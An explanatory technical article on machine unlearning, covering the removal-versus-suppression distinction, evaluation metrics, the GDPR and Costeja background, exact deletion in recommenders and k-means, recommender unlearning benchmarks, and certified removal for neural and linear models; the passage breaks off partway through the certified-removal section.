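# Machine unlearning in language models: the early approximate algorithms and the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks

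## What machine unlearning is and how success is defined

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Suppose a company trains a language model on billions of pages, including a newspaper article about a woman's bankruptcy, and the model now repeats the story to anyone who types her name. She asks the company to make the model forget the article. Research on unlearning covers how the company could do this and how anyone could check that it worked.

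Deleting the file does not change the model. During training, a program runs each text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) slightly toward a better prediction. After training, the company runs only the parameters, and nobody consults the texts again. In late 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy regulators agree on a common reading of the law, addressed this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to the opinion, personal data can stay "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to give it out, and a model usually contains no separate records that someone could isolate. The woman's article has no record of its own in the model. It caused a small shift in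 the parameters that built on a great many earlier shifts and altered the effect of every later one, so nobody can simply subtract it.

The company can train a new model on everything except the article, so that the new model never learns from it. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives two reasons to look for something better. A training run is expensive, and finding everything that has to be removed can be a big job, such as tracking down each reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Requests also arrive one after another. A company could collect them and honour them all at its next scheduled retraining, which Liu considers a practical option, but someone who writes in just after a retraining might then wait a year.

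Four terms come up constantly. The *forget set* is the data whose influence has to go, here the one article. The *retain set* is the data on which the model should keep its performance, in the plainest case all the rest of the training data. The *target model* is the trained model as it stands before unlearning. The *retrained model* is what the company would get by training the same way without the forget set, and it serves as the standard of perfect forgetting. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, put the goal compactly. An unlearning algorithm takes the target model, the forget set and sometimes the retain set, and returns an unlearned model for which

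$$m(f_{\text{unlearn}}, D) \approx m(f_{\text{retrain}}, D)$$

for any measurement $m$ and any body of text $D$.

This standard is demanding because it covers every measurement at once, but meeting it may not remove everything the woman wants removed. If a second newspaper covered the bankruptcy and that report was not in the forget set, the retrained model may well reproduce the story, and so may a perfectly unlearned one. A model so damaged that it produces gibberish will repeat nothing from the article, but it still fails the standard because a retrained model writes good prose.

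### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training starts from random parameter values and uses the texts in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Exact unlearning is therefore defined as a procedure whose possible results have the same probability distribution as the results of retraining without the forget set. Researchers have developed such procedures for simpler systems, including recommenders and clustering. Approximate unlearning is any procedure that takes less computation and should produce a model close to the retrained one. Some approximate methods have a proven bound on how far off the result can be, but most of those for large language models do not. Engineers instead run some additional training steps and then test the resulting model.

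Liu points out that with an exact method, the algorithm is itself the proof, because anyone who inspects the procedure can see that the forget set never influenced the final parameters. Inspecting the parameters alone may prove nothing. For example, if ten points lie perfectly on a straight line, fitting a line to nine of them gives the same result as fitting it to all ten, so someone who has only the line cannot tell whether the tenth point was used. Liu uses this example to explain why an outside auditor may be unable to confirm that a company has unlearned anything, even if the company did it exactly. Because exactness is a property of the procedure, a benchmark that tests only finished models can gather circumstantial evidence at best.

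### Removal and suppression

The company could appear to satisfy the woman much more cheaply by instructing the model, at the start of every conversation, to claim that it knows nothing about her, or by running a filter that blocks any answer containing her name. Both methods are forms of *suppression*, which stops the model from giving certain outputs, whereas *removal* takes the data's influence out of the weights.

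Liu discusses asking a model to pretend that it has never heard of Harry Potter, and notes that doing this well requires detailed knowledge of him. The model has to recognise, for instance, that a question about Hogwarts is off limits too. When the subject is a private person, the instruction must describe the information that nobody should mention, and the model may then leak it.

Take the instruction away and the fact comes back. A customer who asks whether the woman ever went bankrupt gets a polite refusal. An engineer who runs the same weights without the instruction types "In 2009 the court declared her" and reads "bankrupt". Suppression need not sit outside the model, either. A company can train the model to refuse, which does change the weights, and the fact may still be there underneath the refusal. This is the awkward case, since from the outside it looks a lot like removal. (Nor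 does removal guarantee suppression, as the second newspaper's report already suggests.)

### Scores for language models

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. To see how well the model predicts an existing text $x$ of $T$ tokens, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next and averages the negative logarithms:

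$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This average is the *loss*. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1, a token at 0.5 about 0.7, and a token at 0.01 about 4.6, so a passage the model has memorized has a loss near zero. Training gradually lowers the loss on the training data. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works, on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Most unlearning methods for language models are fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

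Loss measures how probable a passage is under the model, but the model may have partly learned a passage that still has a low probability. To judge what the model writes, researchers compare its output with a reference text, often using ROUGE-L. This score is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "the court auctioned her house in March" and the model writes "the court sold her house". The longest common subsequence is "the court her house", which has four words. Recall is 0.57, because the reference has seven words, and precision is 0.80, because the output has five. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, which is 0.67 here.

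ROUGE-L does not measure meaning. "The court never auctioned her house in March" contradicts the same reference but gets an F1 of 0.93 against it. "A judge ordered the sale of the family home" reveals most of the same information but gets about 0.13. A drop in ROUGE-L after unlearning therefore shows that the wording has changed, but not whether the model has lost the knowledge.

*Membership inference* is a test that tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they trained on, so a simple version of the test guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold. To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. For this test, the AUC equals the chance that a randomly picked member has a lower loss than a randomly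 picked non-member. For example, if two articles from the training data have losses of 1.2 and 2.0, and two similar unseen articles have losses of 1.8 and 2.5, the training article has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the test does no better than random guessing.

For unlearning, the members are the forget set and the non-members are a *hold-out set* of comparable texts that the model never saw. A retrained model saw neither, so its AUC is generally about 0.5. Lee and colleagues caution that it can differ from 0.5 if the two sets differ in kind, so they compare an unlearned model with the retrained model's actual score. An unlearning method has to raise the loss on the forget set by the right amount. If it raises the loss too little, the AUC stays high, which Lee and colleagues call under-unlearning.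 If it raises the loss too much, which they call over-unlearning, the forget texts become unusually improbable, the AUC falls well below 0.5, and a tester can pick them out again by reversing the rule.

### Three motives

How much each of these scores matters depends on why someone wants the data removed. The field began with the aim of erasing personal data. Two legal events prompted that aim, and many accounts, including Liu's, conflate them.

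One is a court case about search results. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection agency that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998. The pages announced a property auction to recover social security debts, and he said the proceedings had been over for years. On 13 May 2014 the EU's highest court ruled, under a 1995 data protection directive, that a search engine operator can be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name. This can apply even if the newspaper page stays up and its publication is lawful, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *An internet search engine operator is responsible for the processing* (2014). In unlearning terms, this is suppression. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet for search companies, notes that the delisted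 page remains on the publisher's site and may still appear in searches that don't use the person's name.

The other event is a statute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, dates from April 2016. The European Union applied it from 25 May 2018 and repealed the 1995 directive on the same day. The two events do have a connection: in its guidelines on search engines, the EDPB describes Article 17 of the GDPR as enacted to take account of the right to delisting from the Costeja judgment. But Article 17 reaches further than search results. It gives people a right to have whoever controls their personal data erase it "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

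- the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal ground remains;
- the person objects, and no overriding legitimate ground stands against the objection;
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- the data come from online services offered to a child.

The right has five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. A request can therefore fail on legal grounds before any technical work begins. In an example from the EDPB's factsheet, a search engine may refuse a senior official's request to delist an article about a recent corruption scandal.

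How the right applies to model weights is less settled. In the EDPB's view, regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion gives unlearning a smaller role, as one of the extra safeguards a company may offer. It refers to "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data", which treats removal and suppression as interchangeable.

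For personal data, success is at its strictest. The model should neither repeat the data nor answer questions about them, and membership inference should do no better than it does on a retrained model. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record a hospital removes from a diagnostic model. If a test still reveals that the record was in the training data, it ties the patient to the disease, whatever the model says or declines to say. Speed counts as well. Lee and colleagues take the GDPR to allow 30 days per request, so a company could not hold one person's request until another arrives 31 days later and process both together. (Article 17 itself gives no number of days.)

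The second motive is copyright, which lawsuits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI* have made urgent. An author or publisher mainly wants the model to stop reproducing the text, and ROUGE-L on the model's continuations measures that fairly directly. Lee and colleagues add that an author may also expect the model to lose factual knowledge from the books. Copyright protects expression rather than facts, so it does not clearly require this. Hiding that the text was in the training data seems less pressing here, since a publisher in court would want to show that it was. The harder problem is deciding what belongs in the forget set. As Liu observes, a newspaper can hand over its own articles but cannot list every quotation and retelling of them elsewhere on the web. Liu also suggests that copyright owners may not ask for unlearning if companies pay them properly, though payment would hardly satisfy the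 hospital patient.

The third motive is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. No data owner requests the removal, and there is no list of documents whose deletion would remove the knowledge, so the forget set is a sample of text that represents it. The retrained model is then mostly hypothetical, because nobody can say exactly which texts to leave out of its training data. Liu illustrates the difficulty with the harmless fact that Joe Biden was president of the United States in 2024, which appeared in news reports, books, private messages and the post that used the example.

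Evaluators therefore test the model with questions on hazardous subjects, such as those in the WMDP benchmark. Unlearning succeeds if the model fails those questions but still answers harmless questions on related topics, so that a biology student can still get help. Liu argues that formal guarantees matter less for this purpose than for erasure, since people already deploy models that they judge safe enough. That seems right for ordinary users who come across something dangerous by accident. But a model that has only learned to refuse may offer little protection against someone who wants a weapon, because that person will rephrase the question or, if the weights are public, download and fine-tune them.

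## Exact deletion in recommender systems and clustering

Some models are far easier to correct than a language model, because a program can find what each record contributed and subtract it. In 2015, Cao and Yang examined how widely this approach could apply in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted better recommendations and security as well as privacy. One of their lab members lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for *Jeopardy!*. Google's recommendation service then kept sending news about the show to the lab member's phone, even after he had deleted the search from his history. In malware detection, an attacker can slip misleading samples into the training data, and the detector may then miss real malware until it has unlearned those samples.

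Cao and Yang judge an unlearning method by its *completeness* and its *timeliness*. Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction. A wrong prediction doesn't lower completeness if the retrained system makes the same mistake. Timeliness is the speed-up over retraining.

### Subtracting a record from a sum

Suppose a learning algorithm never looks at individual records and uses only totals over all of them. The model then has the form

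$$\text{model}=\text{Learn}\Big(\sum_i g_1(x_i),\ \ldots,\ \sum_i g_m(x_i)\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a record and each $g_k$ is a fixed function of one record. This is the *summation form*. The operator stores the $m$ sums along with the model. To forget record $x_p$, a program subtracts $g_k(x_p)$ from each sum and runs Learn again. Retraining without $x_p$ would have produced exactly these sums, so it would also have produced this model, and the program never has to go back to the other records.

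Exact deletion is simplest in a spam filter that works by counting. If 100 of 400 spam messages contain the word "prize", the filter estimates a 0.25 probability that a spam message contains it. Deleting one of those 100 messages lowers both counts by one, and the estimate becomes 99/399, or 0.248.

Recommenders can work this way too. A film site often recommends films similar to those a user already liked, and it measures the similarity of two films by comparing the ratings they got from the same people. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

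$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are user $i$'s ratings of films A and B. The formula needs three sums. With three users they look like this:

| | Ratings (A, B) | $ab$ | $a^2$ | $b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | (5, 4) | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| User 2 | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| User 3 | (4, 5) | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Sum | | 42 | 42 | 45 |
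| Sum after subtracting user 2 | | 40 | 41 | 41 |

With all three users, the similarity is 42/√(42 × 45) = 0.966. When user 2 leaves, the program subtracts 2, 1 and 4 from the stored sums and gets 40/√(41 × 41) = 40/41 = 0.976. Recomputing the sums from users 1 and 3 gives the same result. Updating the sums takes three subtractions, regardless of how many users the site has.

LensKit, an open-source recommender that the film site MovieLens uses, adds a complication. It first normalises the ratings, so that generous and stingy raters count equally. User $i$'s rating $r_{ij}$ of film $j$ becomes

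$$a_{ij}=r_{ij}-\mu_i-\eta_j+g$$

where $\mu_i$ is the user's average rating, $\eta_j$ the film's average and $g$ the average of all ratings. Now a single deletion shifts $g$, and with it every normalised rating in the table. Cao and Yang get around this by multiplying out the products in the cosine formula until the film averages and the global average stand outside the sums. Inside remain sums such as

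$$S_{kl}=\sum_i (r_{ik}-\mu_i)(r_{il}-\mu_i)$$

which involve only each user's own ratings and own average. When someone deletes a rating, the program replaces that person's terms and leaves everybody else's alone. In their trials the recommendations always matched those of a retrained LensKit, and the similarities differed by less than one millionth, because of floating-point rounding.

Cao and Yang also tried the approach on a spam filter for social networks and on two detectors of malicious code, PJScan for PDF files and Zozzle for JavaScript. Zozzle is closed-source, so they used a re-implementation.

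| System | Retraining | Unlearning | Speed-up | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.6 | 100% |
| Zozzle | 1 day 2 h | 0.99 s | 95,000 | 100% |
| Spam filter | 30 min | 0.02 s | 84,000 | 99.4% |
| PJScan | 0.157 s | 0.156 s | 1 | 100% |

The recommender's speed-up is modest compared with Zozzle's. In theory it should roughly equal the number of users, which was 72,000 in the largest test. But LensKit must still refresh its table of similarities between every pair of 10,000 films after a deletion. Retraining also takes less work than the theory assumes, because users had supplied only about 1.4% of the possible ratings. PJScan shows no speed-up because its dataset held only 65 files, so starting and stopping the program took up most of the time.

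The spam filter was the only system for which unlearning was not exact. It relies on a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm grows from the data, and that tree has no summation form. Cao and Yang instead switched to a tree-growing algorithm that accepts new examples one at a time, and fed the unwanted messages back in with the opposite labels to cancel the originals. The resulting tree differs from the one retraining would produce. Polluting 1.75% of the training data had cut the share of spam the filter caught from 99.1% to 17.6%, and unlearning brought it back to 98.5%. Zozzle, where the subtraction is exact, recovered from 37.8% to its original 93.1%.

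The privacy test for LensKit used an attack that other researchers had published. The attacker compares the table of film similarities before and after a user adds an item and works out which item it was. Once LensKit had unlearned the rating, the differences were all zero and the attack found nothing. However, an attacker who saved the table just before the deletion could presumably use the same comparison to detect the deletion, since a similarity that changes from 0.966 to 0.976 reveals that a user has left.

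### Learners that work in rounds

In many algorithms, not all the sums can be specified in advance. *K-means clustering*, which sorts points into $k$ groups, starts from $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. An average is a sum divided by a count, so any single round has the summation form. But which points go into which sum depends on the centres' positions from the previous round. Removing one point moves a centre slightly in round one, another point may then switch groups in round two, and by round three the stored sums may no longer match the ones retraining would compute.

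Cao and Yang subtract the deleted point from the final state and resume the rounds from there, expecting the centres to need little further adjustment. PJScan, whose algorithm also works in rounds, needed an average of 2.4 rounds after a deletion, compared with 42 for retraining. If an algorithm has only one possible end state, resuming reaches the same state as retraining, so the deletion is exact.

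K-means can end in different clusterings depending on its starting centres. In such cases, Cao and Yang count unlearning as complete if some possible retraining would have given the same result, which is a generous standard. Suppose that k-means ends in clustering P half the time and clustering Q half the time without Ann's record, but in P nine times in ten with it. If the company deletes her record and resumes k-means from P, the clustering will usually stay at P. The company therefore still ends up with P about nine times in ten, whereas retraining from scratch would give P only half the time. Ann's record still affects how often P occurs, even though retraining without it could have produced either clustering.

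### Deletion as equality of distributions

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, set a standard that rules this out. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, had emailed one of them to ask that researchers stop using the data of participants who had withdrawn. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on its records.

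Let $A$ be a training algorithm, possibly with random steps, $D$ the dataset and $D_{-i}$ the dataset without record $i$. A procedure $R$ is a deletion operation for $A$ if, for every dataset and every record,

$$R(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D_{-i})$$

where $=_d$ stands for equality of distributions. This is exact unlearning written in symbols, and in Ann's case it would require the procedure to return P half the time. The learner may keep notes from training to speed up later deletions. Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, so the only open question is cost.

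Ginart and colleagues consider deletion requests that arrive one at a time, each of which the company has to honour before the next arrives. They measure the average computation per request, including the original training. Any learner has to read all $n$ records at least once, so the average over $m$ requests is at least $n/m$ records per request. They call an algorithm *deletion efficient* if its average grows no faster than this minimum. With a million records and a thousand requests, the minimum is a thousand records per request, while retraining every time means reading a million.

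Fast deletion and privacy are separate properties. As Ginart and colleagues point out, a program that prints its whole dataset can delete a record perfectly but is not private.

### Rounding the centres to a grid

Their first algorithm, quantised k-means, makes the result of training insensitive to tiny changes. Training goes as follows:

1. Choose the starting centres from the data with k-means++, a standard random method that favours points far from the centres already chosen, and record the choice.
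2. In each round, average the points in each group. If a group has fewer than a fifth of the average number of points, blend its centre with the previous round's centre so that it moves less.
3. Shift a grid with spacing $\epsilon$ by a random amount, round every centre to the nearest grid point, and assign the points to the rounded centres.
4. Save the centres before and after rounding, the shift and the group sizes. Stop when the fit no longer improves.

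When a deletion request arrives, the program checks whether the point was one of the starting centres and retrains if it was. Otherwise, it goes through the saved rounds in order, computes where the centre of the point's group would have been without that point, and rounds the result to the same grid. If every rounded centre stays the same, retraining with the same random choices would have produced the same clustering, so the program keeps the centres and updates its saved records. If any rounded centre changes, it retrains.

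Suppose a group of 1,000 points between 0 and 1 has an average of 0.4370, and its centre is rounded to a grid with points 0.05 apart, at 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and so on. The centre rounds to 0.45. If someone asks to delete a point at 0.9, the new average is (437 − 0.9)/999 = 0.4365, which still rounds to 0.45, so the program doesn't need to retrain. Had the old average been 0.4252, the deletion would have moved it to 0.4247, below the halfway mark at 0.425. The centre would then have rounded to 0.40, and the program would have had to retrain. Because the grid's position is random, the chance that a halfway mark falls between the old and new averages is the gap between them divided by the grid spacing, here 0.0005/0.05, or about 1%. In a group of 10,000 points, it would be about 0.1%.

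Every dimension and every round adds another chance of crossing a boundary. Ginart and colleagues prove that the probability of $m$ deletions disturbing any centre, leaving aside the deletion of starting centres, is at most

$$\frac{2\,m\,T\,k\,d^{3/2}}{\epsilon\,\gamma\,n}$$

with $T$ rounds, $k$ groups, $d$ dimensions and $n$ points, where $\gamma$ is the minimum group size from step 2 as a fraction of the average (0.2 in the experiments). The method therefore needs many points and few dimensions. A coarser grid also helps, but it makes the clusters worse.

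### Divide and conquer

The other algorithm limits how much of the computation depends on any one point. It assigns each point at random to one of $w$ subsets, runs k-means separately on each subset, and then runs k-means on all the resulting centres to produce the final ones. To delete a point, the program reruns k-means only on the subset that held it, because the other subsets' centres don't depend on that point. It then replaces the subset's old centres and repeats the final step.

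In their experiments, Ginart and colleagues set $w$ to roughly $n^{0.3}$, rounded to a power of two. For 100,000 points and five groups, this gives 32 subsets of about 3,125 points each, and 160 centres in the final step. A deletion then requires clustering about 3,300 points instead of 100,000, or about 30 times fewer. They measured a 34-fold speed-up on a dataset of this size.

They compared both algorithms with ordinary k-means on five real datasets and one synthetic one. Each algorithm processed a stream of 1,000 randomly chosen deletions, and ordinary k-means had to retrain for every deletion. The *loss ratio* below is an algorithm's sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres, divided by the same sum for ordinary k-means, so 1.00 means equally tight clusters.

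| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | Speed-up: grid | Speed-up: subsets | Loss ratio: grid | Loss ratio: subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype (mouse cells) | 12,009 | 10 | 163 | 16 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Covtype (forest plots) | 15,120 | 52 | 13 | 13 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2 | 25 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Postures (hand positions) | 74,975 | 15 | 64 | 23 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
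| Gaussian (synthetic) | 100,000 | 25 | 526 | 34 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Botnet (network traffic) | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584 | 71 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

Ginart and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 100 times, but that figure combines two methods with very different results. The grid method averages about 226 times and the subset method about 30, never reaching 100 on any dataset. Both methods mostly preserved clustering quality. The worst result was on the smallest dataset, Celltype, where splitting 12,009 points into subsets made the clusters 44% looser. Agreement with the true categories also fell in some cases, such as from 0.32 to 0.25 for the grid method on the synthetic data (on a scale where 1 is perfect).

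The algorithm performed poorly on MNIST, where each image has 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and the factor $d^{3/2}/n$ in the bound is about 290 times larger than for the synthetic data. On average, a deletion request took 45% as much computation as a full retraining, roughly as expected if nearly half of the deletions pushed some coordinate across a boundary.

The definition of exact deletion also assumes that people choose what to delete without seeing the system's internal state. If an attacker could see which subset each point was assigned to and kept deleting from the same one, the subsets would end up with sizes that random assignment wouldn't produce. The distribution of models after deletion would then no longer match the distribution from retraining without the deleted points. The grid method stays exact under such an attack, but an attacker who always deletes a starting centre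 can force it to retrain every time.

### Why deep networks resist both approaches

Cao and Yang list gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, among the algorithms their approach covers. This is formally correct, because the approach applies to sums and each training step adds up a correction from each record in use. But removing a record is difficult for the same reason as with the newspaper article, since each correction builds on all the earlier ones.

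Whether that matters depends on the model. Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, $y \approx wx$, with a single parameter $w$. The direction in which training should move $w$ comes from the quantity

$$\sum_i 2(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i = 2\Big(w\sum_i x_i^2-\sum_i x_iy_i\Big)$$

Two stored sums are enough to compute this for any value of $w$. After subtracting a record from both, a program can replay the whole of training without opening the dataset. Now pass the output through a curve, as neural networks do, so that $y \approx \tanh(wx)$. The quantity becomes

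$$\sum_i 2\big(\tanh(wx_i)-y_i\big)\big(1-\tanh^2(wx_i)\big)\,x_i$$

and there is no longer a way to separate $w$ from the data. No short list of totals gives the answer for every $w$. If removing a record changes $w$ at step one, the program has to go back to all the other records at step two, and again at every later step, which amounts to retraining.

Resuming training from the finished model doesn't solve this either. Cao and Yang warn that resuming may be inexact if the algorithm could never have started from that state, but they expect such cases to be rare. With neural networks they are the norm, because a trained network is very different from its random initialization. If the network already fits the remaining records well, further training on them will barely change it, and the deleted record's influence can remain.

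Rounding to a grid is no better suited to language models. Ginart and colleagues say that it works best when a model has few parameters relative to the number of records, and badly when it has many. With 784 dimensions, the method already retrained too often to be of much use. A language model has billions of parameters, updated over many thousands of training steps, so a deletion would almost certainly change at least one rounded value and force retraining. Ginart and colleagues suggest rounding the training steps instead, with larger batches and fewer steps, but did not test this. They add that approximate deletion may suit large neural models better.

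Dividing the data carries over partly to neural networks. K-means can merge the results from its subsets because each centre is a point that can be clustered again. Networks trained on different data have no comparable way of merging, but a company can keep them separate and combine their answers, as in sharded training.

### Recommender unlearning in 2026

Many recommenders are now neural networks, so they have the same problem. For some years researchers tested unlearning on them with deletions that bore little resemblance to real requests. CURE4Rec, a benchmark from 2024, removes 5% or more of the data at once. In *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues (2025) pointed out that for Bol, a European online shop with over 13 million users, this would mean 650,000 people requesting deletion at the same time, and that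 any company in that position would simply retrain. The experiments in *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (November 2025) still delete 5% of items at random.

In *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) built a benchmark around small unlearning requests that arrive one after another. They also interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. At these companies, a deletion request reaches the model only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, and the retraining itself can take up to a day. A monthly schedule roughly meets the 30-day limit that Lee and colleagues infer from the GDPR, so the stronger case for faster unlearning comes from more urgent requests, such as when someone recovering from alcohol addiction may want a grocery site to stop suggesting wine that same day.

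The benchmark tests two situations. In one, the unlearning algorithm removes interactions with sensitive products, one user at a time, until 0.01% of all interactions are gone. In the other, spammers have added fake interactions equal to 1% of the training data, and the algorithm removes them 256 accounts at a time. The tests cover seven algorithms, nine models and nine datasets. The tasks include predicting a customer's next shopping basket and the next click in a browsing session.

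All seven algorithms are approximate. Lubitzsch and colleagues left out the general exact methods because their running time grows with the size of the training set, which makes them too slow for small requests that keep arriving. The seven algorithms therefore lack the guarantee that Cao and Yang had for LensKit, and the benchmark has to measure whether forgetting worked. For sensitive products, it measures what share of the people who asked for forgetting still find such a product among their top 20 recommendations, and compares that share with a retrained model's.

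The results varied widely. On MovieLens, every algorithm that could run on the best model came within 1.5 percentage points of retraining. On data from the grocery service Instacart, six algorithms scored 23 to 52 points below retraining, and the seventh failed to produce a usable model. When removing spam from a dataset of online shopping sessions, one algorithm, SCIF, almost exactly matched the retrained model's ranking quality, while another, Seif, left the model with almost none. SCIF, which was designed for recommenders, was the most consistent overall. It makes a single correction to some of the parameters, based on an estimate of how much the deleted records had shifted them. The general-purpose methods often got worse as they processed more deletion requests.

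On a set of Amazon food reviews, an algorithm called GIF scored +18 points because fewer of the users who had requested deletion still saw sensitive products than under the retrained model. Lubitzsch and colleagues count that as better than retraining. It probably is better for a person avoiding alcohol, but if the goal is to match the retrained model, GIF missed by 18 points. The difference may come as much from suppressing sensitive products as from removing the influence of the deleted data.

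For practical use, Lubitzsch and colleagues ask for unlearning that is a thousand times faster than retraining, which would cut a day to a minute or two, and about as effective, for instance within 1% of retraining. Most of the combinations they tested miss at least one of these targets. They see more progress on low-latency unlearning in neighbourhood-based recommenders, which compare users or items directly, much as LensKit does. They leave open how to speed up unlearning for neural recommenders.

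## Approximate deletion in neural networks

Nobody can subtract a single record from a trained neural network, so exact deletion generally requires retraining at least part of it. In late 2019, researchers at Cornell and Facebook and a separate group at UCLA proposed the weaker goal of producing a model that is hard to distinguish from one retrained without the record. Around the same time, a group in Toronto and Wisconsin kept exact deletion as the goal and changed how the network is trained.

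### The (ε, δ) condition

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) explain why a small distance between two models' parameters is too weak a definition of "close". Suppose one weight in a linear model applies only to a feature that Ann alone has. Training without her leaves that weight at exactly zero. If an unlearning method shrinks it from 3 to 0.001, the unlearned model is almost identical to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight can tell that Ann was in the data.

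They compare probabilities instead. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the dataset, $x$ the record to delete and $M$ the removal procedure. $M$ achieves *(ε, δ)-certified removal* if, for every dataset, every record and every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)+\delta$$

$$P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big)+\delta$$

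Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. In Ann's case, let $T$ contain every model whose weight for her feature is nonzero. The unlearned model is in $T$ with probability 1 and the retrained model with probability 0, so the first inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ, and any algorithm would satisfy the guarantee with δ that large.

The condition limits what anyone can learn about Ann's deleted record from the finished model. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that the company deleted her record and that it never had one. Leaving δ aside, inspecting the weights can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^\epsilon$. The attacker's confidence can therefore rise from 50% to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1 and 99.3% with ε = 5. The small number δ is roughly the chance that this limit fails, and Guo and colleagues mostly set it to 0.0001. They describe certified removal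 as a guarantee that membership inference will be unsuccessful. That description is fair for a small ε but overstates the protection at ε = 1, the value in several of their experiments.

The same inequality defines *differential privacy*, an older standard for protecting individuals in a dataset. Differential privacy applies it to training itself, so adding or removing any one record must barely change the probability of any resulting model. A company whose training already meets this standard can answer a deletion request by doing nothing. But its training has to hide every record from the start, which usually makes the model much less accurate, while certified removal only has to hide the records that people ask to delete.

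### One Newton step and some noise

The removal procedure relies on Newton's method, which approximates a curve by the parabola with the same slope and curvature and then jumps to the parabola's lowest point. If $w^*$ stands for the trained parameters, the update is

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the slope of the deleted record's loss at $w^*$, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss on the remaining records. With many parameters, $\Delta$ is a list of slopes (the gradient) and $H$ a table of curvatures (the Hessian). The plus sign is there because training stops where all the slopes cancel, so the remaining records have a total slope of $-\Delta$.

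Minimizing the total loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ over the numbers 2, 4 and 9 gives their mean, $w = 5$. There, the loss for 9 has slope 5 − 9 = −4, and the losses for the other two numbers have a curvature of 1 each, or 2 in total. The update that deletes 9 gives 5 + (5 − 9)/2 = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4. It is exact because the loss is quadratic and therefore equals its parabolic approximation. The same holds for least-squares regression with any number of parameters.

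With other losses, a small error remains. Suppose a model with one parameter, trained on three positive reviews and one negative, estimates the chance that a review is positive as $\sigma(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$. Training gives $w^*=\ln 3=1.099$, or a 75% chance. If the company deletes a positive review, retraining would give $\ln 2=0.693$, or 66.7%. The Newton update gives 1.099 − 0.25/0.5625 = 0.654, or 65.8%. At that value, the slope of the loss on the three remaining reviews is −0.026, whereas retraining would make it zero.

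For linear models with a penalty on large weights, Guo and colleagues prove that this leftover slope is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, $C$ the largest slope one record can contribute and $\gamma$ a limit on how quickly the curvature changes. More data therefore makes deletion easier. But even a tiny leftover slope can point in the direction of the deleted record, so they hide it. During the original training, the company adds a secret random term $b\cdot w$ to the loss. Every model trained this way, including a retrained one, now stops where the slope on the data is $-b$ instead of zero. An attacker who finds an odd slope can't tell how much of it comes from $b$, as long as $b$ varies much more than the error.

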